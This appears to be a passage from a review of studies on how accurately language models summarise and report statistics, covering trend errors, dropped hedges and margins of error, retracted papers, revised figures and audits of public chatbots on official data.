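Models have done worse when reading trends from chart images. Nylund, Mankoff and Potluri (2025), in *MatplotAlt*, found a wrong trend in 22 of 100 descriptions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from images, and in 8 of 100 when the prompt included the data table. In *ChartCap* (2025), 20 of 100 captions from several models named the wrong maximum or minimum. Newer models are better at this, and *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) attributes the improvement to the change of model rather than to better instructions. An office that has the data table should still give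 it to the model.

A more recent test of chart descriptions is harder to interpret. In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout label each of their claims as direct, derived or speculative. Of 4,210 numbers in the direct claims, 77.5% matched the reference data. The matching rule is loose enough to accept anything from 3.7% to 4.7% for a rate of 4.2%. But half of the descriptions came from the image alone, and some of the mismatches may be correct calculations, because the prompt allowed simple ones under "direct". The study did not check the numbers in the derived claims, which would have been the most useful here.

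### Finding a pattern in noise

All these tests check whether a trend word matches the figures, which is less than official statistics require. *LLaTiSA* (2026), for example, instructs a judging model to reject a trend statement if the series moves the opposite way, or if the statement presents a short fluctuation as the trend of the whole series. "Unemployment rose" would pass for the invented release, since 4.2 is more than 4.0.

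The nearest thing to a test of whether models call noise a trend is Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*. They showed five models the first five numbers of a series and asked for the regularity in one sentence. A hundred of the series were random, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49. In a second version, the prompt added that the model could answer "random" if it found no significant regularity. The table shows how often each model either called a random series random or offered a rule that fitted it, according to a model judge:

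| Model | Original prompt | "Random" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |

In the remaining cases the models mostly made up a rule that didn't fit the numbers. The judge was o3, which accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers, so it could often recognise a false pattern it had just produced. With the extra sentence, success rates on series with a real rule stayed about the same or improved. Series that followed a rule except for one number remained difficult, and the models got only about half of them right on average even with "random" allowed.

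The original prompt implies that there is a pattern, so people, too, would rarely answer that there isn't one. Prompts for summaries often do the same. For example, "Describe how unemployment changed this quarter" implies a change, and a model that follows it will probably report one. Adding that "no clear change" is an acceptable answer seems sensible, although none of these studies tested this with survey estimates.

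### Calculating in code

The obvious remedy for bad arithmetic is to leave it to a program. In FinVeriQA, Python scored 100% on the calculations. That is true by construction, since Python also supplied the correct answers, but nobody doubts that a computer can subtract. A better illustration comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had a version of QwenVL write a program that produced the whole description. Its averages were right 98.5% of the time, against 49.6% for the version without code. (The version with code was also a larger model, so code may not deserve all the credit.)

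The same experiment separately scored how well the numbers in a description match those in a caption that a person had revised. With code, this score rose only from 0.54 to 0.64, while GPT-4o reached 0.74 without writing code. GPT-4o had an advantage, because some of the captions began as its own drafts. A model can get nearly every statistic right and still leave out many of the figures that a person would report.

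Code can also calculate correctly from the wrong inputs. Rajpurohit and colleagues built a financial assistant in which Python calculates every figure, and another program rejects any answer containing a number that Python did not produce. They asked it how the revenue and margins of the chipmaker NVIDIA had changed in the last quarter. It reported revenue growth of 7.6%, correctly calculated from sample data about AMD, a competitor. The answer passed the check, which tests whether Python produced a number but not which company the number describes. The answer also left out margins, because the code calculated only changes in revenue. Similarly, a labour market summary could present a correctly calculated change in the employment rate as a change in unemployment. Structured queries to an official database, which can return a value with its period and unit, might prevent some of these mix-ups.

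Models sometimes use the right inputs in the wrong calculation. One hidden number in FAITH was the $20.2 million that a fund had paid for a 90% stake in a venture that bought a shopping centre. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the centre's price and answered $55.9 million. Their arithmetic was correct, so a calculator would not have helped. The venture had borrowed much of the price, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro subtracted the debt before taking 90%.

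Rounding causes a subtler problem with official figures. Suppose the unrounded rates behind the invented release were 4.16% and 4.04%. They would be published as 4.2% and 4.0%, and a program that subtracts the published rates would get 0.2. But the real difference is 0.12, which an office working from unrounded data would publish as 0.1. The uncertainty is much greater for relative changes. The rounded rates show only that unemployment rose by between 2.5% and 7.6% of its earlier level. The 5% calculated from them looks exact but is only the middle of that range. If the release prints a change, copying it is better than recalculating it.

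Which comparison to make is a matter of judgement. A summary can set the latest rate against the previous quarter, the same quarter a year earlier or the last peak, and one comparison may show a rise where another shows a fall. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ChartFI*, note that a small local variation can matter more than a chart's most visible feature, depending on the question. People also disagree on such choices. In *SciChartAlign* (2026), evaluators picking the finding that a scientific chart conveys reached a kappa of only 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An office could fix the comparisons for each regular release in advance, as many already do for their own headlines.

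It could fix the verbs in the same way, but a model that relies on a bad rule will do worse than one given no rule. The software that Nylund and colleagues tested can write trend statements from simple rules, and 16 of 100 were wrong. When GPT-4 Turbo was given these statements, it repeated most of the mistakes, in some cases even though it also had the data table. A rule for statistical releases would have to produce "little changed" whenever a change is smaller than its margin of error, which the statistical office would need to supply.

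## Experiments on uncertainty and caveats

The most damaging errors in summaries of official statistics may be those that leave every figure correct, such as dropping a margin of error or making a cautious statement firm. Nobody seems to have measured these errors directly. There appears to be no published test of whether models keep confidence intervals and statements about significance when they summarise statistical releases, and none of the experiments below covers warnings about low survey response. The nearest score comes from clinical trials, where Williams's annotator gave summaries an average of 2.73 out of 3 for statistical integrity. Most of the other evidence is about how models treat cautious wording in science and medicine.

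### Broader claims in science summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how often models broaden scientific findings. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including several versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading journals, and 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles. Coders then looked for three ways in which a statement of results can become too broad. The examples here apply them to labour statistics:

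| Change | Careful wording | Broader wording |
|---|---|---|
| From a limited or counted group to a whole category (a "generic") | "12% of the young people surveyed were unemployed." | "Young people can't find work." |
| From past to present tense | "The rate was 4.2% in June to August." | "The rate is 4.2%." |
| From description to recommendation | "The rate was higher in the north." | "The north needs a jobs programme." |

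A text counted as generalised if its results contained at least one of the three. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who did not know which ones came from models, also coded 100 of them. Their agreement was good, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.95.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows what percentage of summaries had one when four of the models summarised the same abstracts. One prompt only asked for a summary, another told the model to work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

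| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

The paper's best-known finding, that the first three models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, comes from subtracting the abstracts' 20% from those models' results. The range covers three models and three prompts, so it isn't a margin of error. Its figures are net differences, because a few summaries were narrower than their abstracts. Counting only the summaries that broadened their own abstract gives almost the same range, 29–73%.

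Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Such conclusions became more likely for every model that got this prompt except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people told not to think of a pink elephant can't stop thinking of one, but they did not test the explanation.

The paper also recommends Claude for summarising science because no version of it differed significantly from the abstracts. This recommendation goes too far, because it treats a non-significant difference as no difference. With the simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40% of its summaries, twice the rate of the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper lists among the models that overgeneralise, generalised in 41%. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude and 0.047 for ChatGPT, on either side of 0.05, and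 neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the paper sets for this comparison. All of the models now have successors, so the ranking matters less than the method.

### Nearly five times as likely?

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had human-written summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human-written ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract describes this odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely", and Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* uses almost the same words.

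The study's headline overstates its result by treating an odds ratio of 4.85 as a ratio of shares. The odds are the share of texts with a generalised conclusion divided by the share without one. If 40% of the human summaries had such a conclusion, their odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The models' odds would be 4.85 times that, or 3.23, which corresponds to a share of 76%. The models would then have produced not quite twice as many generalised summaries as the doctors did.

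The 4.85 figure also combines three very different models, and two thirds of the 600 summaries came from the oldest, GPT-4 Turbo. Calculated from the paper's coefficients, the odds ratio was about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek, though both estimates are very uncertain.

### Whether a broader claim is an error

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a commentary on the study, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. Summaries have to leave things out, and many readers want the gist without the dose or the length of the trial. Similarly, under the annotator guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence counts as consistent with its source even if it omits specific details or uses broader terms, as long as it keeps the original meaning.

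The comparison with human summaries has a related weakness, because Journal Watch authors are experts writing for experts, and a university press office would probably have been less careful. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this, but reply that an abstract is also a short summary written by people, and that most of the models broadened the abstracts' claims too. They also argue that someone who asks only for a summary has not asked for a wider conclusion. They did not check whether other evidence justified the wider conclusions.

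Lack of space is a poor explanation for changing the tense, since "is effective" is only one letter shorter than "was effective". But the coding does not distinguish trivial changes from serious ones. In one of the paper's examples, an abstract's statement that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer cancers among adults with obesity became "is associated with" in the summary, for the same group. That change seems unlikely to mislead anyone. In another example, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option", which drops the 26 weeks and adds a claim about safety. Because each example counts as one generalised summary, the 26–73% range does not measure how often readers would be seriously misled.

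The objection is weaker for statistical releases. Leaving out the period a rate covers changes the claim, and "the rate is 4.2%" may be false in a month when the rate has moved. A summary can state the margin of error in five words, such as "give or take 0.3 points".

### How people and models rate unquantified claims

Broad wording would do little harm if readers added the missing limits themselves. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, with 192 laypeople (people without a graduate degree) and 240 experts, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. The researchers wrote 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine in three forms: as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of..."), in the past tense, and with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants saw each conclusion in one of these forms and rated on five-point scales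 how widely it applied and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

Generics seemed to apply more widely than the past-tense versions, by 0.36 points on average, and more widely than the hedged ones, by 0.30. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower on this scale than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 lower. The models' ratings were higher than the laypeople's, by 0.25 (ChatGPT-5) and 0.53 (DeepSeek). Their credibility ratings for the generics were also much higher, by 1.05 and 0.69 points respectively.

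Most of these differences are modest on a five-point scale, and a model's ratings are only indirect evidence of how it writes. A question about wording gives more direct evidence. When asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, while DeepSeek, like the people, mostly chose "suggests".

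The past tense raised credibility very slightly, by 0.05 points, which is somewhat encouraging for statistical offices. The hedged versions lowered it by 0.14 points, and many participants disliked "might" in particular because it was too vague to be informative. This supports giving the margin of error rather than writing that unemployment "may have risen".

### Lost hedges

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured changes in expressed certainty in newer models. A model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each text with its rewritten version and decided which of the two stated the finding with greater certainty. It made every comparison twice, with the texts in opposite order, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among five models, which were small versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini plus Qwen3 8B and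 Llama 3.3 70B:

| Task | Share with changed certainty |
|---|---|
| Rewriting one scientific finding as news | 44–75% |
| Paraphrasing one scientific finding | 38–64% |
| Paraphrasing one sentence of a radiology report | 24–38% |
| Simplifying one such sentence for a patient | 13–27% |
| Claims in whole abstracts (several tasks, including summarising) | 15–25% |
| Sentences in whole radiology reports | 2–5% |

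The rates for whole documents are the most relevant to summaries, and they are far below the 75% in the paper's abstract. But Belem and colleagues had people validate the judge only on single sentences. The rates also count slight changes, which people often disagree about. Agreement among the human annotators was only about 0.25 on a scale like kappa's.

The direction of the changes is clearer than their number. In the abstracts, claims became more certain 3 to 11 times as often as they became less certain. By the same judge's count, human journalists had changed the certainty of the same scientific findings in 23.9% of their texts, about half the rate of the best of the five models. Larger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of its news rewrites, although a little under half of those changes were towards caution. A statistical office that asks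 a model for a summary "in the style of a news story" may get similar changes in certainty.

Repeated paraphrasing can add to the effect. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% were more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. Official figures are often reworded several times too, as they pass from a release to a press notice, a news story and then a chatbot's answer.

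Telling the models to keep the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve the original certainty reduced changes in the news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9% on average. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. It was more specific than the request for accuracy that backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee, which may be why it worked better. The two studies found opposite effects of lowering temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalised conclusion at zero than at 0.7, while Belem and colleagues found that distortion rose by 9–20% at zero. The studies used different tasks and models, so their results don't yet support general advice about temperature.

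*Possible or Definite?* (2026) is the closest existing test of whether summaries keep stated uncertainty. It uses 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 statements labelled at five levels of certainty. Three models summarised or revised the documents, and with an ordinary prompt each kept the original level less than half the time. About two in five of the statements that remained had lost their word of caution and become definite. A more careful prompt helped only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also tested on classifying statements by certainty, and most of its errors were between neighbouring levels like "probable" and "possible". A margin of ±0.3 should be easier to keep than these distinctions because a model can copy it, but it is also easy to drop as clutter.

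Unlike studies that find cautious words disappear, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube video transcripts had fewer conversational hedges but slightly higher rates of formal ones, the kind used in official releases.

The source texts may also be changing. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into wide use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. This could be because models remove hedges when researchers use them to polish their writing, or because the field's habits changed. If a statistical office drafts a release with a model, a caveat can disappear before anyone summarises the release.

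### Swapped certainty terms in radiology reports

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) altered radiology reports and checked whether the summaries changed with them, rather than checking whether each summary matched its source. A program swapped terms in the conclusions of 300 reports, using a dictionary of 247 terms that a radiologist had approved. Six models then wrote summaries for patients from the original and altered versions, and GPT-5 judged the summaries. In one example, the program changed "no evidence of" gallbladder inflammation to "cannot exclude", and the summary of the altered report correctly said that inflammation could not be ruled out.

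GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both seem to follow what a report is about more closely than how certain its wording is. GPT-5-mini's summaries failed to reflect 22.3% of the swapped certainty terms (85 of 382), and Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed to reflect 19.6% (75 of 382). Both models did about as badly on descriptions of severity and worse on parts of the body, but much better on names of diseases, where they missed 8.1% and 11.7%. "Suspicious" was one of the hardest words, and both models missed it more than half the time.

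The test may have caused some of these failures. The judge listed the differences it found between the two summaries, and a program searched that list for the swapped terms. The program could have missed a swap if a summary had put "cannot exclude" into everyday words. Some altered reports also had as many as 16 swaps and probably made little medical sense.

Two radiologists checked the judge on 105 cases. Agreement was measured by macro F1, which calculates an F1 score separately for each possible verdict and averages them. On whether a summary preserved the report's certainty, the judge scored 0.54 and 0.52 against the two radiologists, who scored 0.50 against each other. Paschali and colleagues present such results as evidence that the judge does about as well as a radiologist. This is true but not very reassuring, because two raters who answered "yes" to a yes-or-no question equally often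 but at random would also get about 0.50. The radiologists therefore showed no clear agreement on which summaries had altered the certainty. They agreed much more on whether a summary reflected the swapped terms, reaching 0.61 on a three-level scale where chance would give about 0.33, and the judge did about as well with each of them. The failure rates for single terms are therefore more believable than the study's overall scores for certainty.

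The same design would suit statistical releases, with less room for dispute. In the invented release, the quarterly change of 0.2 points has a margin of 0.4. An evaluator could reduce the margin to 0.1, cut the margins of the two rates to match, and leave everything else unchanged. The rise would then be significant, so a summariser that accounts for the margin should go from "little changed" to "rose". If it writes "rose" both times, it is ignoring the margin.

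### An impossibly narrow interval

Keeping an interval is of limited use if a model can't tell what it implies. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with invented workplace chats in which four sources disagree about a number. In one, an analyst puts customer retention at 49%, from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. The other sources put it at about 82%. The analyst's interval is impossible for a sample of that size. The standard error of a proportion p in a simple random sample of n is:

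√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.49 × 0.51/2,400) ≈ 0.0102

This is about one percentage point, so the margin of error should be about 2 points. The analyst's is 0.03.

When they reviewed such a claim by itself, all six models in the study named the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. They also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so this shows knowledge of the flaw more than good judgement. In the chats, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval in only 12–29% of cases. When they did, they still endorsed the source 48–77% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, called the interval suspicious but decided to give the analyst significant weight anyway, and estimated 52–55%.

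Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's influence as the distance the model's estimate moves from the other sources' figure towards the analyst's, divided by the distance between those two figures. With the other sources at 82% and the analyst at 49%, an estimate of 53.5% scores (82 − 53.5)/(82 − 49), or 0.86. A score of 1 would mean the model adopted the analyst's figure. Claude Opus 4.5's average score over three such scenarios was 0.67 when the analyst's statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid.

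The paper concludes that prompts don't fix this, because they make models distrust valid statistics too, but the results in its table are slightly more favourable. When a prompt told Opus 4.5 to check that each source's statistics were consistent, the influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. The smaller models hardly benefited, and some gave impossible statistics more weight when given a detailed checklist.

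These models were weighing up sources rather than summarising a document, and a summary that copied a misprinted interval from a release would still be faithful. The finding matters more for assistants that combine an official estimate with figures from elsewhere. If models treat precision as a sign of quality, they could favour a source that claims two-decimal precision over an office that honestly prints ±0.3. The result also shows a risk in checking a model's reasoning instead of its answer, since a doubt in the reasoning may never reach the reader.

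### Retracted papers and revised figures

Some caveats appear only after a document is published, as when a journal retracts a scientific paper. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on 217 widely discussed papers, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or otherwise in doubt. They gave the model each paper's title and abstract 30 times and asked it to assess the research quality. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers had average scores between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

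They also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. One claim that got a positive answer, about the earliest known species of cheetah, was based on a forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

Because the prompts contained no retraction notices, the experiment tests the model's memory rather than its summarising. Two further papers were accidentally entered with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and they scored 1.01 and 1.13 on the four-point scale. Thelwall (2026) found the same contrast in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* when he asked models directly. Three open models described 82–88% of 161 retracted papers as not retracted. But in another part of the study, three papers had "RETRACTED" at the start of their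 titles, and the models detected this in eight of nine attempts when they had the full text.

Revised statistics pose a milder form of the same problem. A revision is routine and doesn't discredit the earlier release, but it replaces the figure. In the invented release, the previous quarter's 4.1% became 4.0%. If a model learned the 4.1% in training or found last quarter's release in a search, the text it read doesn't show that the figure is out of date. The model is also less likely to have seen the change elsewhere, because a revision of 0.1 points isn't news, as these retractions were. A statistic that an office withdraws because of an error is closer to a retracted paper, and a model could keep repeating it for years.

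The accidental notices and the three marked titles are very few cases, but they suggest that a notice usually works if it is in the text the model receives. An office that revises or withdraws a figure would therefore do well to mark the old release in its title or first line. A banner on the web page may be lost when software extracts the text, and the OECD has a similar concern about footnotes. Asking a model why a figure changed is less wise, because when the models in Thelwall's study recognised a retraction, the detailed reasons they gave were usually wrong.

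## Tests of public assistants on official figures

Most people who get a statistic from a chatbot ask it a question rather than give it a statistical release to summarise. The assistant may answer from what its model memorised in training, from web pages it finds, or from a file the user has uploaded. A test of public assistants can therefore measure memory, search or reading, and only reading resembles summarising. Search still matters, because an assistant can faithfully summarise the wrong page and give the wrong figure.

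The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that reference periods and revision notes can get lost when AI systems pass on official figures, and that a superseded series may keep circulating. Its evidence for the second warning is the experiment in which Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT about retracted papers, but tests with real statistics give more direct evidence.

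### Growth rates for the G7

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth rates and forecasts for most of the world's economies in its *World Economic Outlook*. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, tested whether ChatGPT could return them. They asked for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue, and entered the same prompt 25 times under three conditions. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, gives the results:

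| Condition | Prompts | Correct | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one conversation | 10 | 34% | Search, or memory if ChatGPT didn't search |
| Each in a separate conversation | 10 | 17% | The same |
| All in one conversation, with the latest issue uploaded | 5 | 14% | Mainly reading |

Tebrake and colleagues probably calculated these percentages from individual figures. They can't have used whole answers, because ten answers can only give multiples of 10% and five can only give multiples of 20%. A table for seven countries and eight years has 56 figures, so if 17% were right, a typical table would have nine or ten correct figures, with nothing to show which ones.

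The IMF's summary of the paper leaves out two important details, the version of ChatGPT and how closely a figure had to match the report's to count as correct. If 1.2% counted as wrong where the report has 1.1%, many of the errors may have been small. Some of the wrong figures may also have come from an earlier issue of the report, since the IMF revises its estimates and the figure for 2025 was still provisional when the paper came out. The summary describes the wrong answers as "dangerously 'reasonable'", which fits either explanation.

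In *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) gives an example of a wrong answer that looks reasonable. An AI tool gave 117.1 for a government's debt ratio. The October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, so the answer lay between the two but matched neither. It would just pass the 5% tolerance in Katwe and colleagues' Quantity Hallucination Index if compared with the gross figure.

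The 17% is the best guide to what a new user would have got, because it comes from ten fresh conversations. Within one conversation, ChatGPT's earlier tables remain in its context and it may repeat them, so ten tables may amount to little more than one observation. The 34% could just reflect a good first table, and the 14% a bad one. Uploading the report didn't solve the problem, but the test is too small to show that uploading made things worse.

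Even so, it's odd that uploading the report didn't help, because Claude Sonnet 4 made few mistakes in the FAITH experiment when it only had to look up one table cell in a company report. The difference is probably in how the model received the figures. Zhang and colleagues supplied the report's tables. The *World Economic Outlook* is a long document, and a chatbot may search an uploaded file for relevant passages instead of reading all of it. It could then miss the right table, or find a row of figures without the headings that give the years. It could also ignore the file and answer from memory.

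The layout of a document does affect retrieval. The OECD cites a study in which retrieval accuracy was 90.7% on well-structured policy text and 85.6% on a less structured collection. That gap is far too small to explain a score of 14% by itself. Uploading only the page with the right table would be an easy way to find out whether ChatGPT had trouble finding the figures or copying them. (The IMF's test on its own country reports, which the next section describes, is closer to ordinary summarising.)

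### One question about 1973

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a test of search with a single question. Its authors, the data scientists Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness, asked a range of assistants for the change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. They chose a year from before the web because few sites would have the figures. They ran the test on 4 and 5 June 2025 and took the current ONS series as the right answer. The table shows what the tools returned, in percent:

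| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, current series | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Copilot, second attempt | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Google's search summary | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 or 5.8 | 13.2 or 3.7 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
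| Duck.ai | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Only Gemini was right on the first attempt. Claude and DuckDuckGo's search assistant gave no figures. Claude found the correct ONS page, but its link showed annual instead of quarterly data, which may be why it didn't answer. DeepSeek and Duck.ai cited no sources, so their figures may have come from memory.

Repeating the question often changed the result. Copilot gave a wrong answer and then a correct one to the same prompt, Perplexity gave different figures each time, and ChatGPT declined to answer when asked again on a later day.

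Nellis and Furness also ran Llama 3.1 without web access, which tested only its memory. In four attempts within one conversation, it gave first-quarter growth as 0.5%, −1.5%, −0.8% and −0.7%, even though its earlier answers were available to it. The actual figure was 4.9%. A small DeepSeek model, also offline, gave four made-up figures but labelled them hypothetical and told the user to consult the ONS.

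ChatGPT's four figures exactly match an old page for the same series, with data ending in 2018, that was still on the ONS website. The ONS later revised the first quarter from 5.0% to 4.9% and the second from 0.1% to 0.2%. The answer was therefore faithful to its source but out of date, and a checker that compared it only with the cited page would pass it.

Nellis told Research Live that the errors came primarily from searches that selected old web pages (*Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*). That explains ChatGPT's answer and possibly Copilot's first one, but not most of the others, because a revision of 0.1 points can't turn 4.9% into 1.7% or 9.6%.

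Google's search summary probably made a different mistake, presenting changes on a year earlier as changes on the previous quarter. The four quarterly ONS changes compound to growth of 3.7% from the last quarter of 1972 to the last quarter of 1973, and 3.7% is one of the two figures the summary gave for the fourth quarter. An office can't prevent this kind of error by marking an old page as superseded.

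One obscure question is not enough to rank the assistants, and all of them have changed since the test. When Nellis and Furness returned to the question in September 2025, Gemini and Google's search summary at least agreed with each other. An assistant would probably do better on last month's unemployment rate, which appears on hundreds of pages, although more of those pages would also be out of date a month later.

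### Wrong numbers in news answers

Broadcasters have tested the same assistants on far more questions, but about news rather than statistics. In February 2025 the BBC published an audit in which its own journalists judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The audit found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism. The audit also found that 19% introduced factual errors, including wrong numbers and dates.

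In one of the BBC's examples, which could easily have come from a statistical release, ChatGPT and Perplexity described a rise in the energy price cap as UK-wide, according to the trade publication Press Gazette. The rise didn't apply to Northern Ireland, as the BBC articles they cited made clear. The assistants had found the right source, so the error came from dropping its caveat about coverage.

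The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then repeated the exercise with 22 organisations in 18 countries. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 2,709 answers that the broadcasters collected from the free versions of the four assistants in May and June 2025. Their journalists found significant problems in 45% of the answers. The most common were with sourcing (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

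The 20% is the closest figure to a factual error rate, but it covers names, dates, quotations and descriptions of events as well as numbers. The rate ranged from 18% to 22% across the four assistants. Gemini had significant problems of any kind in 76% of its answers, far more than the others, mainly because of poor sourcing. The judges worked for organisations whose articles the assistants use, which may have made them strict.

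Two of the questions have a single number as the answer. Excluding sourcing, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The number of host countries was fixed, but the death toll had changed from day to day, and articles with different figures were still online. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often combine articles published at different times. When statistics are revised, the older figures also stay online, so the death toll question is the better guide to how assistants handle revised statistics.

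The EBU also compared the BBC's answers from the two rounds. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% of 362 answers to 25% of 237, which the report describes as a small improvement. The margin of error on that change is about 7 percentage points, so the fall is too small to show that accuracy improved. The fall in problems of any kind, from 51% to 37%, is too large to be due to chance. It may understate the progress, because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones.

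A later test suggests the problem persisted in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This figure isn't directly comparable with the EBU's 20%, because the questions were different and Forum AI counted any factual error.

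### Shorter answers about government services

For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a language model write about 22,000 questions and expected answers from pages on gov.uk, the UK government's website, about benefits, taxes and other services. They then asked eleven models up to 7,355 of the questions without giving them the pages, so the models had to answer from memory. The model that declined most often did so in only 1.4% of cases.

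The experiment's only change was to add three sample questions and answers to the prompt, after which the average score fell for six models and rose for five. The Open Data Institute, a London research organisation that led the work, announced that forcing models to be more concise had lowered their accuracy. That would matter to statistical offices because summaries have to be short, but the experiment didn't force shorter answers, since the limit was 1,024 tokens throughout.

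One pattern in the detailed results fits the announcement. Five of the six models whose answers became shorter scored lower, and four of the five whose answers became longer scored higher. However, the score measures more than accuracy. It is an F1 score like ROUGE's, but instead of shared words it counts claims that the expected answer supports, and it caps recall at 1.

Suppose the expected answer contains 10 facts. A long answer with 12 supported claims and 3 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. A shorter answer with 8 supported claims and no unsupported ones has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 is also 0.89. If the shorter answer left out one more fact, its score would fall even though it contained no errors. The lower scores may therefore partly reflect omissions. In a summary of the invented release, an omission would mean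 leaving out the response warning rather than getting the rate wrong.

The scores also look too high. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median score of 0.92, which requires at least 86% of the claims in the answer to be supported. But its answers contained on average nearly 17 more claims than the expected answers, which were about 500 characters long. Such a short text can hardly support that many claims, so the judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, probably counted many claims as supported that weren't in it.

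### The same questions every day

Nellis and Furness repeated their question a few times. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact did this systematically in 2026 for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The test measures the answers users receive, whether they come from the model's memory, from search or from both.

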